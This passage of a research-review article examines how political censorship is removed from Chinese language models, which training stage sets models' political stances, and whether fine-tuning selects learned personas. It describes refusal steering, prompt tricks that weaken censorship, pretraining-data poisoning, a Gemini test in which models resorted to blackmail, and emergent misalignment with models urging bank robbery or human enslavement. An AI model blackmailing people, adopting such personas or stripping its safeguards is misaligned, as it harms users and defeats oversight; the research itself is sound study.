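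Microsoft says on its Azure platform that DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets of training examples. If so, the knowledge in those answers was already in the model, and training made R1 more likely to use it. Microsoft doesn't explain how it got R1 to answer questions that R1 normally blocks, or which answers it threw away. Its choice of answers could still have given the model a slant.

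Few people now seem to use the resulting model. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no company has offered it through that marketplace since December 12, 2025.

### Removing refusals without examples about China

Casademunt and colleagues have stronger evidence that censored models contain information that they leave out of their answers. They studied two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which often make false statements about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions and selected 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. For the 90 in their main test, they collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. For a question about how people in China remember June 4, 1989, for example, the facts include the use of candles and of the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

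They then fine-tuned the models on examples of general honesty, none of which concerned the censored topics. In some, an assistant told the truth despite instructions to deceive the user. In others, it confessed to having deceived the user earlier. Ten answers per question from the smaller model together contained 26% of the facts before training and 73% afterwards. The model must have learned these facts earlier, because the training examples did not include them.

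Training on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset that moved Llama 2 to the left in Chen and colleagues' experiment, also made the model's answers more truthful, though by a smaller amount. When Casademunt and colleagues kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model, honesty fell. Even ordinary answers from a censored model may therefore pass on some of its behavior.

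R1 was too large for the researchers to fine-tune, so they tried changing only the prompt. They took an updated R1 from May 2025 and put 16 questions on other subjects, with truthful answers, before the sensitive question. The model's answers became much more accurate. But when they tested Qwen3, replacing the truthful answers with random chat also had some effect, so a long conversation may itself disrupt the censorship. None of the methods they tried stopped every false answer.

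Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity as it writes. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used it on an 80-billion-weight Qwen3 model. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over prompts that the model refused and over prompts that it answered. In the simplest version of the method, the difference between the two averages gives a direction:

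$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

The bottom of the fraction scales $v$ to a length of 1. While the model writes, the method shifts its activity along that direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha s v$$

The scale $s$ is suited to the layer, and the user sets $\alpha$. Negative values of $\alpha$ push the model toward answering and positive values toward refusing. Using a negative $\alpha$ with a refined version of $v$ removed nearly all the political refusals, while the model still refused harmful requests and did almost as well as before on general tests. Setting $\alpha$ back to zero restores the censorship.

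García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that their method adds no bias because it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and only lifts a restriction. This argument depends on what they counted as a refusal. Newer Chinese models often answer with a government narrative instead of declining, so the researchers used another model to sort the answers. It counted such narratives as refusals, and whoever writes its instructions decides which views count as evasion. This is a sensible way to catch soft censorship, but it means that the direction $v$ probably reflects differences in stance as well as the difference between answering and not answering.

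The three researchers work for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models. Its *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes how the company removed more than 300 billion of R1's weights, including those it identified as storing political restrictions, and then trained the remainder to restore the model's accuracy. In July 2026 the company did something similar with two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports that most scores stayed within a few points of the originals. GLM's score rose from 25.6 to 30.2 on one coding test and fell from 42 to 38 on another test.

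Deleting the weights responsible for the censorship would be closer to literally removing it than anything Perplexity or Microsoft did. But the results come from the company itself, on its own benchmark. Its researchers also found in the steering study that refusal is spread across many dimensions of a model's activity, which makes it less likely that a few specific weights contain it. The retraining after the deletions could also explain some of the change. Quantizing the finished models, as Rager and colleagues did with R1 1776, would show whether the refusals return.

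### Removal or replacement

Suppose a user asks whether Taiwan is a country. The original R1 replies that Taiwan has always belonged to China, and a retrained copy replies that Taiwan is an independent country. Perplexity would say that it had removed a bias, while a Chinese official would say that an American company had put its own view in.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Taiwan elects its own government and has its own army and currency. The People's Republic of China has never governed it. Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945. An answer that leaves all this out keeps information from the user. If a retrained model includes it, the retraining has removed a restriction, whoever wrote the training examples. The phrase "since ancient times" is partly a checkable claim about history.

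These facts don't settle whether Taiwan is a country. Only about a dozen governments formally recognize it as a state, and the United States isn't one of them. International lawyers disagree about whether a state needs such recognition. A model takes a side in this dispute if it says either that Taiwan is part of China or that it is a country, so retraining a model to switch from the first answer to the second replaces one position with another. "Removal" is a fair word if the retrained model instead describes what each government claims and how other countries treat Taiwan.

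The Chinese government would not accept that last answer as neutral, because it regards the question as closed. The objection has some merit, since presenting a matter as disputed is itself a choice of framing. But readers can verify that the dispute exists, and they can still learn the government's position from an answer that reports the dispute.

The same distinction applies to Xinjiang. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows the state held people in "internment-type facilities". The facilities exist, and China has acknowledged running them under the name of vocational training centers, so the second model's answer corrected a falsehood. Governments disagree on the legal question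 of whether the treatment of the Uyghurs amounts to genocide, so a retrained model that simply answered yes would present one side's position as fact.

Many answers mix fact with political judgment. Tangermann's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* describes how Multiverse's version of R1 answered a question about the constitutional amendment that let Xi Jinping stay in office beyond two terms. The original model repeated the government's talking points, while the modified one discussed the dangers of concentrating too much power. That concern is reasonable, but it is a political judgment, and the training or the choice of examples may have encouraged it.

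A model can answer Perplexity's question about Nvidia's share price without taking a position on who owns Taiwan. The original R1 changed the subject, while R1 1776 answered the question. This is good evidence that a restriction is gone, but little evidence of whether Perplexity put another view in its place.

Existing tests are poorly suited to distinguishing removal from replacement, because most compare Chinese models with Western ones. Multiverse uses the response rates of Meta's Llama and a Mistral model as its standard for an uncensored model. Casademunt and colleagues took their facts from an OpenAI model, keeping only those that appeared in at least 3 of its 20 answers and that a Google model confirmed. This works well for dates and names but cannot catch mistakes or omissions that American models share. In Ko's test on Taiwan, a balanced account of both governments' claims could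 fail.

Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1 or R1 1776 gave answers closer to those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that they treated as relatively unbiased on China. The original R1, once made to reason, was closer 70% of the time, and R1 1776 30%. If Perplexity had simply given R1 an American chatbot's opinions, R1 1776 should have been closer more often. But it may have scored badly because of its factual errors, or because it had become more hostile to the Chinese government than o3-mini.

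Researchers could score facts and positions separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) partly does this. It identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in versions of R1 and Qwen3, turns the feature up and down while the model answers 30 questions, and has another model rate how much the answers agree with those positions and how censored they are. A low agreement rating could mean either a balanced answer or an opposing one, so the test would also need to rate agreement with the US or Taiwanese government's positions.

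Asking about disputes that don't involve China, such as the one over Western Sahara, would also help. A model that describes both sides of that dispute but calls Taiwan independent has probably learned a position on Taiwan in particular. Perplexity could answer much of the question about its own model by publishing the 40,000 training answers, since anyone could then count how many take a side.

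## At which stage of training political positions are set

The refusals that returned in the compressed copy of R1 1776 suggest that later training can outweigh a behavior without erasing it. Two groups of researchers have studied which stage of training gives ordinary models their political positions in the first place, and their findings seem to conflict. One group followed models through post-training and concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets most of their stances. The other compared models with their training data and found that base models already lean the same way before SFT begins.

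### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights each, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained one copy of each on WildChat, the log of real chatbot conversations, and another on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. They saved the models at regular intervals during training and asked every saved version their 550 questions to see when the average stance on each topic changed.

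Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and essentially all of that rise came within the first 9% of training steps.

The 9% mark is early, but the run was long. The model went through about 256,000 conversations three times in batches of 128, or about 6,000 steps. The researchers saved a version only every 500 steps, so 9% probably refers to the first saved version, which had already trained on about 64,000 conversations. The change may have come much sooner, since Chen and colleagues needed only 100 answers to shift Llama 2.

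Alpaca, by contrast, barely changed the same model's neutral share but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Each dataset's effect matches its content. Among examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o classified 72.3% of those from WildChat as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive. The makers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold political views. But WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's chatbots, which often declined to take sides, and another OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's.

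Bhatia and colleagues also examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples. About 62% resembled refusals, and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality the Llama model learned was therefore probably a habit of not answering. Users would notice this change, but it is weak evidence of which side the model would take if it did answer.

### Preference training with similar and opposed answers

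Next, the researchers trained the SFT models on preference pairs using three methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The pairs came from two public collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 from each.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training changed the models' values very little. Most of their figures support this, but with UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both larger than the shift Alpaca had produced in Llama on immigration.

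They attribute the generally small shifts to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers favor a carbon tax, preferring the clearer one teaches the model nothing about carbon taxes.

To test this explanation, they built pairs that did disagree. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two collections and had a large Qwen model write one answer in favor of a given value and one against it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the preferred one. In the other version, the labels were reversed. The table shows how far each method raised the average probability of the rewarded stance in the Llama model trained on WildChat:

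| Method | Immigration, support rewarded | Immigration, opposition rewarded | Abortion, support rewarded | Abortion, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | -0.01 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |

The paper's main text mistakenly reports 0.46 as a rise in support for immigration. The appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

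Preference training can therefore change a model's stances a great deal when the two responses in each pair take different stances. DPO made the model oppose abortion at least 90% of the time, with fewer than 900 pairs per topic if the prompts were spread evenly.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to take but moves the model only partway toward a stance that conflicts with its earlier training, because the method compares the model with its starting point. The immigration figures loosely fit this explanation, but the abortion figures don't, since DPO raised opposition slightly more than it raised support.

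The researchers point to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model as a limit on how far the model's stances move. When they weakened the penalty, the stances moved more. PPO also learns from answers that the model writes during training, so if the model almost never argues against immigration, PPO has few such arguments to reward. DPO and SimPO instead train on arguments that have already been written.

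SimPO's loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a difference in length between the two answers from distorting the comparison, which is one of the jobs the reference model does in DPO. The number $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO produces small shifts because training has little left to correct once the model reaches that margin. But they also found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference. If reaching the margin were what stopped the shift, a larger margin should have allowed a larger one.

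A simpler explanation for DPO's larger effect is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Following common practice for each method, the researchers used a rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. Their additional tests varied the penalty and the margin but not the learning rate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the larger effect comes from DPO itself.

The ranking also changes with the starting model. In models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO raised it by 0.26. These figures need checking, because the appendix lists identical shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, which is probably a copying error.

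Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference model, and they report a test result consistent with this. In the standard theory, a larger $\beta$ does so, and they describe the corresponding setting in PPO in the standard way. Either they reversed the labels for DPO or something else in their setup outweighed the normal effect, so anyone who reuses their settings should check which way $\beta$ works.

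### Evidence from Gemini

A finding from a much larger model family also points to SFT. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them SFT but none of the later training. The team compared them with the released models on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, a programming task that offered a chance to cheat, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the released ones throughout, which surprised the researchers.

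None of these tests was about politics, and the team warns against assuming that the result holds for other companies' models. The comparison shows that the stages after SFT added little, but it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining because the two versions share the same pretraining.

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that display it often fails to remove the trait. The researchers studied three habits of Gemini, including doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, each time with answers from a different model. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and resorted to blackmail, but these habits largely disappeared when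 it was trained on the original Olmo answers instead.

They then looked for the examples responsible. Dates came up in the answers to 734 prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed most of the doubt about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

The researchers list several possible reasons. Milder signs of a habit may remain in examples that look harmless. The model may also infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it should be, and adopt the matching habits. Or, with no examples left, it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The results favor the first two explanations for blackmail and doubts about the date, because training on answers from a different model removed both habits even though the pretraining was the same.

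Political habits may work the same way. A company that deletes every answer about Taiwan from data written by a Chinese model might still end up with a model that avoids the subject. Casademunt and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca also suggests this, since general answers written by a DeepSeek model were enough to make Qwen3 less honest about censored topics. The company would probably do better to keep the questions about Taiwan and replace the answers.

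### The political direction of the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) began with the training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose three open models whose pretraining data does not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the American nonprofit EleutherAI. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had two language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral included everything without a clear political lean, such as recipes and sports reports.

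| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance is largest in the SFT data, although a smaller share of that data is political. Frequent keywords in its political examples include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", so some of these examples are probably safety data, which teaches a model to decline offensive requests politely.

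The labels are imperfect. On a set of news articles that people had already rated, the two models together correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from well-known news outlets and again found more from the left. This check still depends partly on the classifier, although they call it independent, because they counted only documents that the classifier had marked as political.

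They next measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each dataset, they counted the documents that supported a policy ($S$) and those that opposed it ($O$), and calculated

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The result runs from -1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, when every one supports it. One of their tables, labeled with the datasets of the previous Olmo generation, lists the counts for restricting migration. In the pretraining sample, 413 documents supported restrictions and 588 opposed them, which gives -0.17. In the SFT sample, 17 supported them and 87 opposed them, which gives -0.67. Both samples lean against restrictions, but the SFT sample leans much more strongly.

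To find the models' own positions, Ceron and colleagues used the same 239 voting-advice statements as Weeber and colleagues. They then calculated how closely each model's positions on the eight issues followed those in its data. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
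| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 0.66 | -0.09 to 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues take the high correlations in base models as a sign that pretraining has already established the link between data and politics. The later versions of Olmo 3 mostly express the same positions as the base model, but more strongly.

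With only eight issues, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap almost completely, so the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 may be due to chance. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

The way the issues are worded also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Support counts as left-wing for four of them, such as expanding the welfare state, and as right-wing for the other four, such as restricting migration. Any dataset or model that leans left overall will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. A left-leaning model will therefore correlate strongly with a left-leaning dataset even if the model's lean came from somewhere else. The pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Olmo's positions would probably also correlate strongly with Pythia's data, on which Olmo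 never trained.

It is also unclear what counts as "before SFT", because Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on some assistant-style text during midtraining. Olmo 3 is the only one of the three with open data and saved models from every stage, so the comparison between stages relies on a single model family.

### State media in pretraining data

To show that pretraining text causes a political lean and doesn't just correlate with it, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model's lean changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*.

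They first checked how much of this material reaches training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long passages shared with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matches in the dataset.

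The researchers used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data had included very little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same period, or ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave every copy the same instruction training in English. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model that had received only the instruction training.

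After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and called China a democratic country.

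The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favorable than another, but not by how much. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence than it does earlier. The researchers used LoRA to save computing power, as many partisan fine-tuning projects do. The experiment therefore shows that news articles can give a model a lean that survives later instruction training, but not how strong the effect would be if the articles were scattered through trillions of other tokens.

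Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was close to half. State media may not explain the whole difference, because ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favorable to China than English writing is. In a wider test of 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its language, models tended to give more favorable answers about governments in countries with less press freedom when asked in the local language.

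Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and reports that they still praise China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English, and that they can complete more phrases from state media word for word. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages. Chinese web text alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because American models also train on it. DeepSeek's choice of data or its post-training must account for at least some of it.

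A lean from pretraining does not always survive SFT so well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted on public websites can get past a developer's filters into pretraining data. To measure the effect, they trained small models from scratch on data including a little text favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens and raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points. After SFT on ordinary chat and safety examples, only 2.6 points remained. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points.

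Several differences could explain why the lean faded here but persisted in Llama 2. Graf and colleagues mixed the planted text throughout pretraining, whereas Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last. Llama 2's instruction training was also in English while its answers were in Chinese, so that training may have had little effect on them. Finally, a preference between two aircraft makers is narrower than a view of a government, which comes up in many kinds of text.

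### How the findings fit together

The studies by Bhatia and Ceron and their colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues asked open questions and counted neutral answers. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with statements, and their score for training data leaves neutral documents out. An invented example shows how SFT can change one measure and not the other. Suppose a base model's answers on immigration shift like this, with direction calculated by the stance formula above:

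| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| After SFT | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

This model's share of neutral answers about immigration has risen by 0.38, the same as in the Llama model trained on WildChat. Users would notice a change this large, but among the answers that take a side, support is still about twice as common as opposition.

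Most likely, pretraining gives a model a political direction, and SFT determines how strongly and how often the model expresses it. Training on WildChat makes the model more reluctant to take positions, and training on Alpaca makes it agree more readily. Olmo 3's SFT data leans the same way as its pretraining data but more strongly, and the model's positions become stronger after SFT.

This is what happens in ordinary post-training, where nobody is trying to change the model's politics. Deliberate training can change the direction. DPO on opposed answers made Llama argue against immigration and abortion, and the partisan datasets of Chen and colleagues reversed GPT-3.5's lean on every topic they tested. The direction may usually persist only because ordinary SFT data rarely opposes it.

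Some of the political lean that SFT adds may come from another model's pretraining. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the example answers in Olmo 3's SFT data, and GPT-4.1's politics came partly from the web text OpenAI trained it on.

Researchers could separate the two stages by pretraining one model on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then giving copies of both the same left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral SFT data. If the models still differed after the same SFT, the difference would have to come from pretraining. Waight and colleagues came closest to this design, but they added their text to an already pretrained base model. Training a model the size of Olmo 3 from scratch would cost millions of dollars, although Graf and colleagues' largest model took only about nine hours to train on a small cluster. A study of that size could at least show whether SFT weakens political leans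 as much as it weakened a preference for Boeing.

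## Whether fine-tuning writes new views or selects learned ones

Pretraining text includes union leaflets, libertarian blogs and party newspapers, and a model that predicts all of them well must learn how each kind of writer argues. When a few thousand examples turn a left-leaning model into a right-leaning one, fine-tuning may have replaced the old view with a new one, or the model may have learned both views in pretraining and fine-tuning changed which one it gives by default. Which of these happened affects what the model will say on topics outside the fine-tuning data, and whether its old answers could come back.

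### Overwriting and selection

On the overwriting account, fine-tuning replaces a model's stored position on an issue with a new one. On the selection account, the model learns to imitate many speakers during pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate a particular one.

The fullest statement of the selection view is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In their view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and stories about AI. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

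A simplified formula shows why selection could be cheap. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of those of several speakers:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that speaker $k$ would give answer $y$ to request $x$, and $w_k$ is that speaker's share of the mixture. Each training example raises the shares of the speakers who were likely to give that answer. If there are only two speakers, one on the right ($R$) and one on the left ($L$), then after $n$ examples

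$$\frac{w_R'}{w_L'} = \frac{w_R}{w_L} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_R(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_L(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the right-wing speaker starts with a share of 1% and is twice as likely as the other speaker to give each training answer. Ten examples multiply the ratio of their shares by 1,024, which raises the right-wing speaker's share to 91%. The model also becomes more likely to express that speaker's views on every other subject, although no example mentioned them. Real fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and doesn't perform this calculation, so the numbers only illustrate the idea.

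The accounts make different predictions:

| | Overwriting | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Examples for each view to be changed | A few examples that identify a speaker |
| Topics outside the training data | Little change | A shift toward that speaker's other views |
| The old behavior | Gone, unless someone trains it again | Still in the model, and fairly easy to bring back |

Both accounts could be partly true. Fine-tuning might select a political outlook the model had already learned, and also add a new fact that was not in its pretraining data.

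### Changing the speaker with a prompt

If a model has already learned the views of many kinds of people, a prompt should be able to elicit them without further training. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested this on seven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, each described briefly by details such as a job, a background or an interest. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the ideological range, and those with at least 70 billion covered up to 49%.

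The researchers then added an explicit political label to the descriptions. A right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label worked less reliably, moving three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics. The larger models all moved as intended, which fits the selection account if larger models learn to imitate a wider range of people.

No weights changed, so the models could already produce all these answers. But the test's fixed options make it hard to distinguish a change in politics from a change in how a model answers questionnaires. The experiment also doesn't show whether fine-tuning uses the same ability. The prompting comparison by Graham and colleagues is more useful here, because prompting GPT-4.1 with examples and fine-tuning it on the same examples moved it in the same direction.

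Fine-tuning can still go further than a prompt, by changing a default that a prompt cannot fully override. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, told a small Qwen3 model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 76% of them. After they fine-tuned it to accept such requests, it accepted all of them with no instruction. When instructed to refuse, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26%, whereas the original model had accepted none.

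### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning selects views a model has already learned comes from outside politics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. It is hard to explain as fine-tuning writing new views, since none of the examples expressed a view about humans.

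Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it by training models on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about any one of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect.

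To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, then turned up the 1,000 most promising ones to see which made the original model misbehave. They named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models.

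Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened the imitation because these characters were likely to give the bad answers in the fine-tuning data. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that they trained to give bad answers.

The method may favor this conclusion because the sparse autoencoder learned its features from GPT-4o's pretraining data and would probably have missed any that fine-tuning created from scratch. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones.

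Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that provides evidence without depending on such tools. It kept the same insecure code in the training examples and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for the insecure code. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. If fine-tuning simply wrote bad behavior into the model, the same code should have had much the same effect. The selection account can explain the difference, because a programmer who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, while one who slips it in unasked is probably malicious.

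The small size of the change is also consistent with fine-tuning selecting views the model has already learned. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this update has only 8,192 numbers. That leaves little room for separate new opinions about medicine, money and human beings, but it may be enough to strengthen a character the model has already learned.

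The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 small updates, each on four examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, lowered the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. This suggests that the broad misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code are partly separate.

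In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found another sign that earlier learning shapes the result. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training by using its internal activity on the test questions, recorded before that training.

### Where the selection account runs into trouble

If bad characters in web text are the source of emergent misalignment, training on that text should bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers to test questions misaligned, and then looked for the features responsible. Turning up a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, more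 than any of the fine-tuning had. Features picked at random almost never had such an effect.

Next they searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. But training on the same content did change the models' behavior after a language model rewrote it as requests and answers.

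This result is consistent with selection, because a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a villain's speech in a novel is evidence about the villain. Agiza and colleagues found something similar in politics, where partisan posts barely moved their models until each post was paired with a request. But Vetter and colleagues suggest that text written by a language model may have some other property that causes the effect. Waight and colleagues also shifted Llama 2's view of China with plain news articles, so the question-and-answer format isn't always necessary.

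Tests outside politics have also given mixed results. Graham and colleagues found that economics training changed GPT-4.1's preferences about food and vacations, but hardly changed its view of whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Training on musical taste had a similarly broad effect. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning selects learned views and the model has learned which tastes and opinions tend to go together in people.

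*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports results that are harder to explain. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to support coastal American teams and another to support southern ones, then asked both to rate nine political statements from 0 to 9. If fine-tuning simply selected learned views, the southern copy would be expected to move right and the coastal copy left. The copies' answers changed, and some were radical, but the paper found no clear reason for the particular changes. With only nine questions, it's hard to tell an unexpected pattern from noise. The sports content may also not be the cause, since Kamal and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems could move a political score too.

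### How closely behaviors are tied together

Selection implies that a speaker's traits should change together. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely they do. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, and found that the two rates followed roughly the same line for all five models:

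$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

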